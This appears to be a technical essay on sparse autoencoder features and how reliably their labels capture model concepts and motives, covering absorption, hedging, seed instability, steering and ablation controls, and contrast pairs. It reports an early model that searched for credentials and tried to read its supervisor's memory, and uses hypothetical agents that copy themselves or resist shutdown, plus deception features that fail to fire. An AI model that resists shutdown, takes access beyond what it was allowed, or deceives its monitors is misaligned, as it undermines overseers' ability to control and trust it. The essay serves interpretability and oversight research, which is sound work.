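Let p be the direction for a general concept, an AI avoiding shutdown, and c the direction for a narrower one, an AI copying itself to escape shutdown. The two are orthogonal unit vectors, and c is present only when p is. A text in which an AI pleads not to be shut down produces the activation vector p, and a text in which it copies itself to escape produces p + c.

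The obvious solution gives F the direction p and a second feature, G, the direction c. On p + c, each fires with strength 1, for a total activation of 2. But G's decoder could instead point along (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. G alone then reconstructs p + c exactly by firing with strength √2, or about 1.41. F must not fire on this text, or the decoder would add p twice. F's encoder can have the weights p − c, whose dot product is 1 with p and 1 − 1 = 0 with p + c, so F fires on p alone but not on p + c.

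| Text | F and G without absorption | Total | F and G with absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pleads (p) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| The AI copies itself (p + c) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ on every text of the second kind. Training an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations similarly favors absorption, because it uses one of the k places instead of two, leaving room for another feature.

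Training can also reach this solution gradually. If G takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the total activation on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof, in which the total falls from 2 to 1 because the length of the decoder directions isn't fixed.

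Suppose feature F fires only on texts about shutdown avoidance but misses those that involve copying, where feature G fires instead. If 40% of the texts about shutdown avoidance involve copying, F's recall is 0.60 and its precision is 1.00. Detection tests rarely catch low recall, so F's label would still score well. G's label would probably mention only the copying, although G also represents shutdown avoidance.

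Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data with four concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, more general concept, the feature for the general concept stopped firing on examples containing both.

Later runs used less regular data. In one, the strength of the general concept varied. On a text with both concepts at full strength, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it didn't fire at all once the general concept dropped to 0.75. In another run, the narrow concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. F's case is probably more like this second run, since an AI agent can also copy its files as a routine backup. A monitor with a high threshold for F would then miss copying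 because F fires on it only weakly.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need to know when a feature should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used spelling because the first letter of a word is unambiguous. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few examples, such as that "tartan" begins with T, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations on that word and used them to train a probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that learns from examples with known answers. For each probe, they then looked for the SAE feature with the most similar encoder direction.

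The letter features varied widely in quality, and no SAE did as well as the probes. Features in the sparsest SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in the densest tended to have the reverse.

One feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short". A feature that fires on variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

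To test whether the model used that contribution, they set each feature's activation to zero and measured how much less the model favoured the correct letter. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, zeroing what remained had no significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from a feature that people would label as being about that one word.

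The absorption rate extends this test to many words:

1. Find the feature or features for a letter. A second feature counts as part of a split if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and likewise for a third.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate the effect of removing each active feature.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
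5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

The similarity threshold is so low that roughly one in nine random directions would pass it in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the effect of removing the feature. The rate is still probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the letter feature fires weakly and words for which several narrow features together encode the letter. It also can't be calculated beyond layer 17, since by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

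Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. Among the Gemma SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in those with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and higher in sparser ones.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows how an SAE's size affects its features, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

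They also measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, an average of 40 of them active per token. *C2R* reports 0.19 for an SAE of the same size and type, at the same layer and trained on the same corpus, but with 100 active features. This fits the finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. The absorption rate depends at least as much on the model. With 100 active features, it was 0.15 in Llama 3 8B and under 0.01 in Qwen3-8B.

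### From spelling to motives

Nobody has comparable ground-truth labels for motives. Measuring absorption in F would require a large set of texts in which we know for certain whether an AI wants to avoid shutdown, and a probe that finds the same concept in the model's activations. Applying the spelling result to F is therefore an inference.

Absorption might also affect features for goals and intentions, because it requires a general concept, a narrow one that mostly occurs alongside it, and pressure to use few features, none of which is specific to spelling. Pleading, copying and delaying are related to shutdown avoidance in roughly this way, as white lies and forged documents are to deception.

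But absorption may be unusually common for first letters. Every common word is a narrow concept that is likely to get its own feature, and the word "short" always starts with S. Self-copying by an AI is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE may have no feature for it that could absorb that part of F. The model may also lack a single direction for shutdown avoidance in general. Absorption in motive features is likely, but the rate of 0.49 for letters is almost no help in predicting how much to expect.

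Even moderate absorption makes it hard to interpret a feature's inactivity. Suppose a "deception" feature has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60, and an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains deception. If the feature does not activate, the chance falls to (0.10 × 0.40)/(0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90), or about 4%. That is some evidence of honesty, but it does not rule out deception. Deception features have failed to activate while models lied, although absorption is only one possible reason.

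Checking more transcripts may not help much, because absorption doesn't make a feature miss texts at random. If a feature missed each deceptive text independently with a probability of 0.40, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 0.0001. But if the feature misses one kind of deception completely, and a model uses the same kind every time, the feature will miss all ten whenever it misses the first, so the chance of missing all ten is still 0.40.

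### Remedies

Using a smaller SAE is the simplest way to reduce absorption, because it has fewer narrow features to absorb the general ones, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that this causes a different fault. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated concepts, it reconstructs the activations better by mixing some of the second into the feature for the first. In an example where the narrow concept accompanied the general one a fifth of the time, the single feature contained about a quarter as much of the narrow direction as of the general one.

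This is called hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't always remove it. Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was worst in those with 4,096 or fewer, but all of them showed some. In a small SAE, F might fire on every kind of shutdown avoidance while its direction partly represents pleading or science fiction.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to combine the benefits of small and large SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features to reconstruct the activations separately from its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features, and from all of them. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If F is among the first 2,048 features and G isn't, F has to activate when an AI copies itself, because otherwise the smallest reconstruction would lack p.

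With 40 active features per token, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. On average, one feature per letter was enough, compared with three for the standard SAE. The share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. However, the innermost group is effectively a small SAE, so it hedges more. Giving the five reconstructions different weights can improve the balance between hedging and absorption, but doesn't eliminate either.

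*C2R* changes the penalty instead. The ordinary penalty treats each text separately, while this one looks at a whole batch and applies to pairs of features with similar decoder directions. For features i and j it is:

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared activations over the batch.

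In a batch of ten texts about shutdown avoidance, suppose four involve copying. The total activation is 14 without absorption and 11.7 with it, so the ordinary penalty favors absorption. With the new measure, the sum in brackets is √10 + √4 = 5.16 without absorption and √6 + √8 = 5.28 with it, so absorption is now penalized slightly more. The factor ρ² widens the gap. F and G are at right angles without absorption, so the penalty is zero, but absorption raises their cosine similarity to 0.71 and the penalty to 2.64.

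The accompanying proof that the bracketed sum discourages absorption assumes a condition that held for 88% of the absorbing pairs in a trained SAE. The table gives averages over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. The output score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect. The label score is the accuracy on a detection test.

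| SAE | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Output score | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 | 0.931 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

C2R removes about two thirds of the absorption with no loss in reconstruction, while Matryoshka training removes about four fifths with a small loss. C2R also adds little to the training time. Its main risk is merging or pushing apart features that have similar directions for good reasons. "An AI wants to avoid shutdown" and "an AI discusses its own shutdown" could be such a pair, and an auditor needs to keep them separate.

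The label scores are the same to three decimal places, although the absorption rates differ by a factor of five. An auditor who compared these SAEs by their label scores could not tell that one had far more gaps. All of the absorption rates were measured on first letters, so it is unknown how much either method would improve F's recall.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

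Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Overlap was lower in larger SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher in SAEs trained with the summed sparsity penalty than in those that keep the k largest activations. Earlier studies of small SAEs trained with the summed penalty on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap.

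Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause. It gets worse with longer training, for example, whereas agreement between seeds improves.

A feature can have a good label and still not reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. Features found with more seeds had higher detection scores on average, but some unmatched features also scored well. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.87, while its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. If F appeared with one seed in five, its label could pass every prediction test, but an auditor using one of the other four SAEs would not find F.

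Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The higher figure is probably due in part to the smaller SAEs and to a test that ignores the encoder.

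The unstable features also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features' labels were mostly about spelling and punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Labels about phrases and broader groups of meanings were more common among stable features, which is mildly encouraging for F.

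Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. The SAEs seem to have divided this region along different axes, just as a flat surface can be described with many different pairs of axes. For example, one seed might divide the region around shutdown into pleading and copying, and another into fear and escape. Each set of labels could describe its own SAE well, but there would be no particular reason to treat either as the way the model itself divides the subject.

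If the SAE's training code and data are available, this is straightforward to check by training a few more SAEs with other seeds and looking for F's direction in each. When a feature supports a claim about a model's motives, the result is worth reporting next to the label.

### Features made of other features

A feature that reappears with every seed can still be a mixture. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

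A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts with descriptions such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce a part like the last one, because in absorption a feature for one word takes over the direction for its first letter. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

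The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To test the breakdown, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's own label from five options. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The set of parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that large SAEs build many of their features by combining the features of smaller ones.

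An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by combining concepts into a single feature, even when the concepts are independent. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features and activate two for each object, while a large one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. So a "blue square" feature doesn't show that the model represents blue squares as a single concept.

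F could be a combination of this kind. Its direction might break down into directions for AI systems, switching things off, reluctance and first-person speech, each of which the model also uses elsewhere. The label "the AI wants to avoid being shut down" would then describe the combination accurately, even though the model might have no separate representation of that wish. If adding F's direction made the model plead not to be shut down, any of the four parts could be responsible. An experimenter would have to add the parts one at a time to find out which.

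## Testing a label by intervening on the feature

Testing whether F pushes the model towards avoiding shutdown requires changing F's activation while the model runs and recording how the model's behaviour changes. Raising the activation is called steering, and setting it to zero is called ablation. Prediction scores can't show whether F has this effect, because they only compare F's activations with text.

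### Changing one feature

Jørgensen and Hansen use a common procedure, which has five steps for each token:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation vector x.
2. Compute the feature activations and the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace F's activation with a chosen value α and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode the edited activations and add e back.
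5. Pass the result to the rest of the model.

The decoder only adds up columns, so the five steps come down to one small change:

x_new = x + (α − z_F) d_F

Here z_F is F's original activation and d_F is its decoder column. If F fires at 3.0 and α is 10, the intervention adds seven times d_F. Ablation sets α to 0, which subtracts three times d_F in this example. On a token where F is inactive, ablation changes nothing.

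Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back keeps the comparison fair. Without it, the model would also lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so its output could change for reasons unrelated to F.

A simpler method adds the same multiple of d_F to the activation vector at every token. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses this method. A negative multiple steers the model away from the feature and, unlike ablation, subtracts the direction even at tokens where the feature is inactive.

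### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues use this kind of experiment to score labels. For each feature, they collect 40 passages that activate it, eight from each fifth of its activation range, and cut each passage off at the first token where the feature fires. An explainer reads ten of these passages, along with the tokens that steering made more probable, and writes a label for what the feature promotes. They use the other 30 passages for scoring.

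The model continues each scoring passage twice, by up to eight tokens. One continuation is ordinary. For the other, the researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction from the last token of the passage onwards. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the resulting text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the pipeline records how probable it finds the label as the next words. The score is:

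S = E_x [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(ℓ | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(ℓ | g) ]

Here x is a passage, i is text from the steered model G_I, g is text from the ordinary model G, ℓ is the label, p is the scorer's probability, and E denotes an average. If the scorer gives the label a probability of 0.004 after the steered text and 0.001 after the ordinary text, that passage contributes ln 4, or about 1.39.

Strong steering could make almost any feature look easy to label, since a model that repeats "shutdown" after every prompt leaves little doubt about the feature's effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's ordinary and steered predictions:

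σ = E_x [ Σ_t P(t | x) log( P(t | x) / P_I(t | x) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t. P is the ordinary probability, and P_I is the probability under steering. If only two tokens are possible, and steering moves their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. For each feature, the pipeline searches for the multiple that brings the divergence within 10% of a target.

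One control was an SAE with 131,072 random directions, labelled and scored in the same way. The other kept the trained features but shuffled their labels. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features with their own labels scored higher than either control, and the gap between trained and random features widened with stronger steering. Trained features scored higher in later layers, but the effects of random directions were still hard to describe in those layers.

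The score also had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so a high fuzzing score is no sign that a feature's effects are easy to describe. The correlation doesn't show that accurate labels describe effects badly, because the comparison involves two labels per feature, one written from the text that activates it and one from its effects.

Eight tokens give little space to express a motive like the one in F's label. A steered continuation about engineers switching off a server would probably also increase the probability the scorer assigns to that label, so intervention scoring can still confuse a motive with its topic.

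### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature can score poorly on prediction and well on intervention when its effects are simpler than its causes. For example, the feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation has a detection score of only 0.6. It fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and a label that described all those contexts would have to capture much of the computation the model uses to predict the word.

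The opposite happens with features that mainly register what the model has just read. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both tendencies in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steered the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated:

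P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked listed token among the model's predictions, p is that token's probability, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

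Suppose F detects threats of shutdown. Steering with F would then make the model react as if someone had just threatened to switch it off, and it might protest or politely accept. Its reaction would depend on how later layers respond to a threat, so it would be weak evidence of whether F represents a wish.

Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. Since both rely on lists of tokens, a low score there may only mean that no single token expresses what the feature represents. This could easily be true of a feature that represents a motive.

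### Labels that predict firing but not effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates in OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. Among 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, average recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50, with both terms used as they were for F.

In the paper's causal test, the experimenters replaced neurons' activations with their values on a different input. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The experimenters used several such tasks, covering numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to it, replaced the activations of the top few per cent, and counted how often the answer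 changed as predicted.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with labels about numbers had somewhat more effect. In every case, choosing neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on others worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained useful information about which neurons mattered, and most of it was missing from the labels.

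These were neurons, not SAE features, and no single neuron changed the model's answer on any task. But *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found a related mismatch between when SAE features in GPT-2 small fire and how much they affect the answer. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features fired much more when one particular name was the answer, but the more selective a feature was for its name, the less effect it tended to have on the answer (r = −0.56).

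Rewording the prompts also substantially weakened the features' effects, even where the features still fired as before. This result comes from a small model and a single task, but it is a reason to test a feature's effect on the kind of text where its label will be used, which for F means agents' transcripts rather than short stories.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

If labels written from activating text describe a feature's effects poorly, they can be written from the effects instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared two ways of doing this against the standard method. In one, the explainer reads the tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours and disfavours. In the other, it reads the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers steer the model with the feature on 32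 random prompts.

One study tested how well a label describes a feature's effects by having the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while steering the feature at four strengths. It repeated this with two random features, which gave three sets of 12 short texts. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To test how well the label describes what activates the feature, the study had another model write five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.

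The table gives the results for SAEs trained on the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of about three percentage points.

| What the explainer worked from | Passed the test of causes | Passed the test of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56% | 50% |
| Tokens the direction favours | 20% | 48% |
| Tokens that steering changes | 25% | 53% |
| All of this material together | 63% | 52% |
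| The three separate labels, joined | 39% | 56% |

Labels written from examples were much better at describing causes. The differences on effects were small in this SAE but larger in some others. For SAEs on GPT-2's feed-forward layers, labels written from examples passed the test of effects 34% of the time, no better than guessing.

The two kinds of label can both be right and still differ. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the labels describe a feature that helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar, and in 23 the label based on the decoder direction was a more general version of the other. In another 23, each label described a different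 part of what the feature does, and in 13 they had no clear relation.

An auditor who saw a feature labeled "war" activate while a model was writing a pricing plan might suspect hostility. The label based on the text that activates the feature would correct that impression, which is a good reason to include both labels in a safety report that cites a feature.

### Choosing features that steer

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, researchers steer a model towards a concept while it follows ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAE features did badly when the benchmark appeared. Arad and colleagues suspected that many of the features were unsuited to steering, and used the output score to remove them.

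In their own tests, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The remaining features produced more of the expected words, but random subsets of the same size did not. The comparison is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. AxBench is a fairer test, and the table gives its overall ratings for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

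| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

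The selected features scored about three times as high as SAE features did in the original benchmark. But the unselected features in the same experiments also scored higher than those in the original benchmark. Selection by itself raised the rating by 86% in layer 20 and by only 21% in layer 31.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen got SAE steering close to the LoRA result by improving the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag that best fitted the posts it fired on, kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, the average rating was about the same as LoRA's. Prompting still did better overall, but only slightly better on the rating for including the concept.

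The output score made only a modest difference to these results. So for the best-matched features, firing on a topic was a fairly good sign that intervening on the feature would produce text about that topic. This is more encouraging than the results for neurons. However, the labels were all topics, and a model can write about a shutdown without trying to prevent one.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful in research, where it can help confirm that a label doesn't just reflect a coincidence in the corpus. Few developers would choose steering over a prompt for everyday control of a model.

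### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering with a feature whose label sounds like a bad tendency. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired at intervals and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory.

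If the feature represented a drive towards unsafe action, steering towards it should make the model search for credentials more often. Anthropic added the feature's direction at various positive and negative strengths, generated many continuations of the transcript at each strength, and had a language model judge whether each one continued the search. Separately, it measured how often the model refused.

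Moderate positive steering strongly reduced the search because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This effect appeared at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. Negative steering also reduced the search, but without the refusals. The model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider looking in the supervisor's memory.

| If the feature were | Steering towards it should make the search | Steering away should make the search |
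|---|---|---|
| A drive to act unsafely | More common | Less common |
| A warning that holds the model back | Less common | More common |
| Observed result | Less common, through refusal | Less common, through ordinary methods |

In some other settings, moderate positive steering made the misaligned action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. An experimenter who tried only one strength could have concluded that such a feature promotes the action or that it prevents it, depending on the strength.

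Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. At low strength, steering makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. At high strength, the negative connotation engages what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which competes with the action and can override it. As evidence, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotion concepts. The ten most similar emotion concepts were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

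The explanation fits the results, but the evidence from emotions is weak. The three most similar emotion directions each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for under 2% of the squared length of the feature's direction. Directions for negative emotions probably also resemble each other, in which case the ten matches provide much less evidence than ten independent matches would.

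A simpler explanation might work as well: the feature might represent risky code purely as a topic. Steering away from the topic would then make risky methods less likely to come up. Steering towards it would make the whole task look like a request for dangerous code, which Anthropic trains its models to refuse. To test this, researchers could remove the negative-emotion component from the feature's direction and steer again. If refusals still rose, the negative connotation would not be needed to explain them.

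On either account, the feature's firing during the search suggests that the model represented the code as unsafe, which matters for judging what the model recognised about its own action. The firing doesn't show that the model was drawn to unsafe code. Similarly, if F fires while an agent copies its files to another server, the agent may be representing shutdown as something to avoid, or as something it would be wrong to resist.

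The result also shows why experimenters should record what the model does instead of an action, as well as how often the action disappears. A count of zero credential searches doesn't distinguish refusing a task from completing it safely. A steering result may also hold for only one version of a model, since Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training.

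### Controls for steering and ablation

**Abnormal strength.** Steering can push activations well outside their normal range. If F never exceeds 9 on real text, the model's behaviour with F at 60 is weak evidence of what F does at 3. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the text became more degenerate when they raised the maximum divergence from 0.5 to 1, so they kept the lower values. A dose curve, which plots the behaviour against many strengths, shows whether an effect begins within the feature's natural range and whether it later reverses. Anthropic's curve plots strength as a fraction of the activation vector's average length, which makes features easier to compare, but readers also need to know how strongly the feature fires without steering.

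A large enough change in almost any direction can alter what a model does, so the basic control is to steer with random directions. In experiments on whether Claude Mythos Preview recognises tests, Anthropic built control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These had smaller effects on misaligned behaviour, or no statistically significant effect.

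Steering with a random direction is a fair comparison only if it changes the model's predictions about as much as steering with the feature does. Two vectors of equal length can change predictions by very different amounts, so matching the KL divergence between predictions with and without steering is safer than matching length. A label like F's also needs a stricter control, in which the model is steered with a direction for the topic of AI systems being switched off. If that direction produces as many protests as F does, the protests are not evidence that F represents a wish.

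The measure of behaviour needs the same care. He et al. steered Qwen3 models with features that fired on an example of a refusal. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a feature that only made such phrases more likely would have passed this test.

Steering with F may show that F can produce a kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in the original case. For example, steering might make an agent plead for its life even if F was inactive when the agent copied its files. To test whether F contributed to the copying, the experimenter can cut the transcript just before it, generate many continuations with F intact and many with F ablated, and compare how often the agent copies its files.

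Testing a label by ablating its feature, F, takes a fair number of continuations. If the agent copies its files in 40 of 100 ordinary continuations and 38 of 100 with F ablated, the difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so F could still be responsible for a substantial share of the copying.

Ablation can also fail because other features carry the same information or because later layers compensate. In Munigety's experiment, ablating a name feature lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits. The correct name led by 3.73 logits on average, so a drop of 0.7 would take it from about 42 times as likely as the wrong name to about 21 times as likely. With fifteen such features ablated at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Those fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for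 the whole SAE, so much of the information the model used was probably outside them.

Absorption creates a similar problem, since ablating F does nothing on texts where a narrower feature has replaced it. The experimenter can ablate F together with related features, including any that fire in its place, and compare the result with that of ablating a random group that disturbs the model's predictions equally. If the behaviour persists after the related features are ablated, F is less likely to be involved, though features outside the group could still carry the same information.

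If ablating F stops the copying, F may still represent the topic of shutdown rather than a motive, because an agent that can't represent shutdown can't plan to avoid it. The experimenter can check by also ablating F while the model does a harmless task on the same subject, such as summarising a notice that a server will close on Friday. If the summary no longer mentions the closure, F is at least partly a feature for the topic.

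## Labels for goals and intentions

F's label, "the AI wants to avoid being shut down", doesn't specify which AI. It could be a robot in a story, an assistant a user is asking about, or the model itself. Prediction scores and steering can't identify the AI on their own, because the same result may support one meaning and count against another.

### Four readings of one label

The label has at least four readings, and each claims more about the model than the one before:

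1. Topic: the text is about an AI that someone is going to shut down.
2. Character: an AI in the text resists being shut down.
3. Situation: the model represents itself as the one facing shutdown.
4. Motive: a state of the model's own pushes its actions towards preventing shutdown.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | F fires on passages about AI shutdown whatever the AI wants, including manuals and policy documents | F is silent on many such passages, or fires on any text with the word "deactivate" |
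| Character | F fires when an AI resists and is silent when the same AI accepts | F fires about equally on resistance and acceptance |
| Situation | F fires when the model learns that it will be replaced, but not when it learns this about another system | F fires just as strongly for other systems or for robots in films |
| Motive | F fires before the model acts to prevent shutdown, and ablating F makes such actions rarer without harming other work on the same subject | Changing F makes no difference across many chances to prevent shutdown, or the effect vanishes when the prompt no longer supplies the goal |

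Anyone can check the topic and character readings by looking at the passages that activate F. Checking the motive reading also requires records of what the model does.

A feature that represents a model's situation, such as being replaced, is easily mislabeled as a motive, such as wanting to avoid replacement. A model writing a handover note for its replacement has to represent that it is leaving, but it may not object to leaving. If the feature fires throughout the note, that supports the situation label and adds almost no support for the motive label.

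A single case of good behaviour doesn't refute the motive reading either. F could make an agent more likely to copy its files even when its instructions have a stronger effect and prevent it from doing so. Evidence against a motive therefore has to come from many situations where the agent could prevent the shutdown, including some where doing so would be easy and no instruction forbids it.

### Contrast pairs

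A contrast pair is two passages that differ in the claimed concept and match in everything else. Four kinds of pair help to separate the readings of F's label:

| What changes | One passage | The other passage |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting or accepting | Told that it would go offline at noon, the assistant objected. | Told that it would go offline at noon, the assistant agreed. |
| Fiction or the present task | A character in a novel reads a notice that an AI will be retired on Friday. | The model finds the same notice in its working folder. |
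| Another agent or the model | "The scheduling agent will be retired on Friday." | "You will be retired on Friday." |
| Stated or implied | "You will be switched off on Friday." | "Your successor starts on Friday, and the server has room for one of you." |

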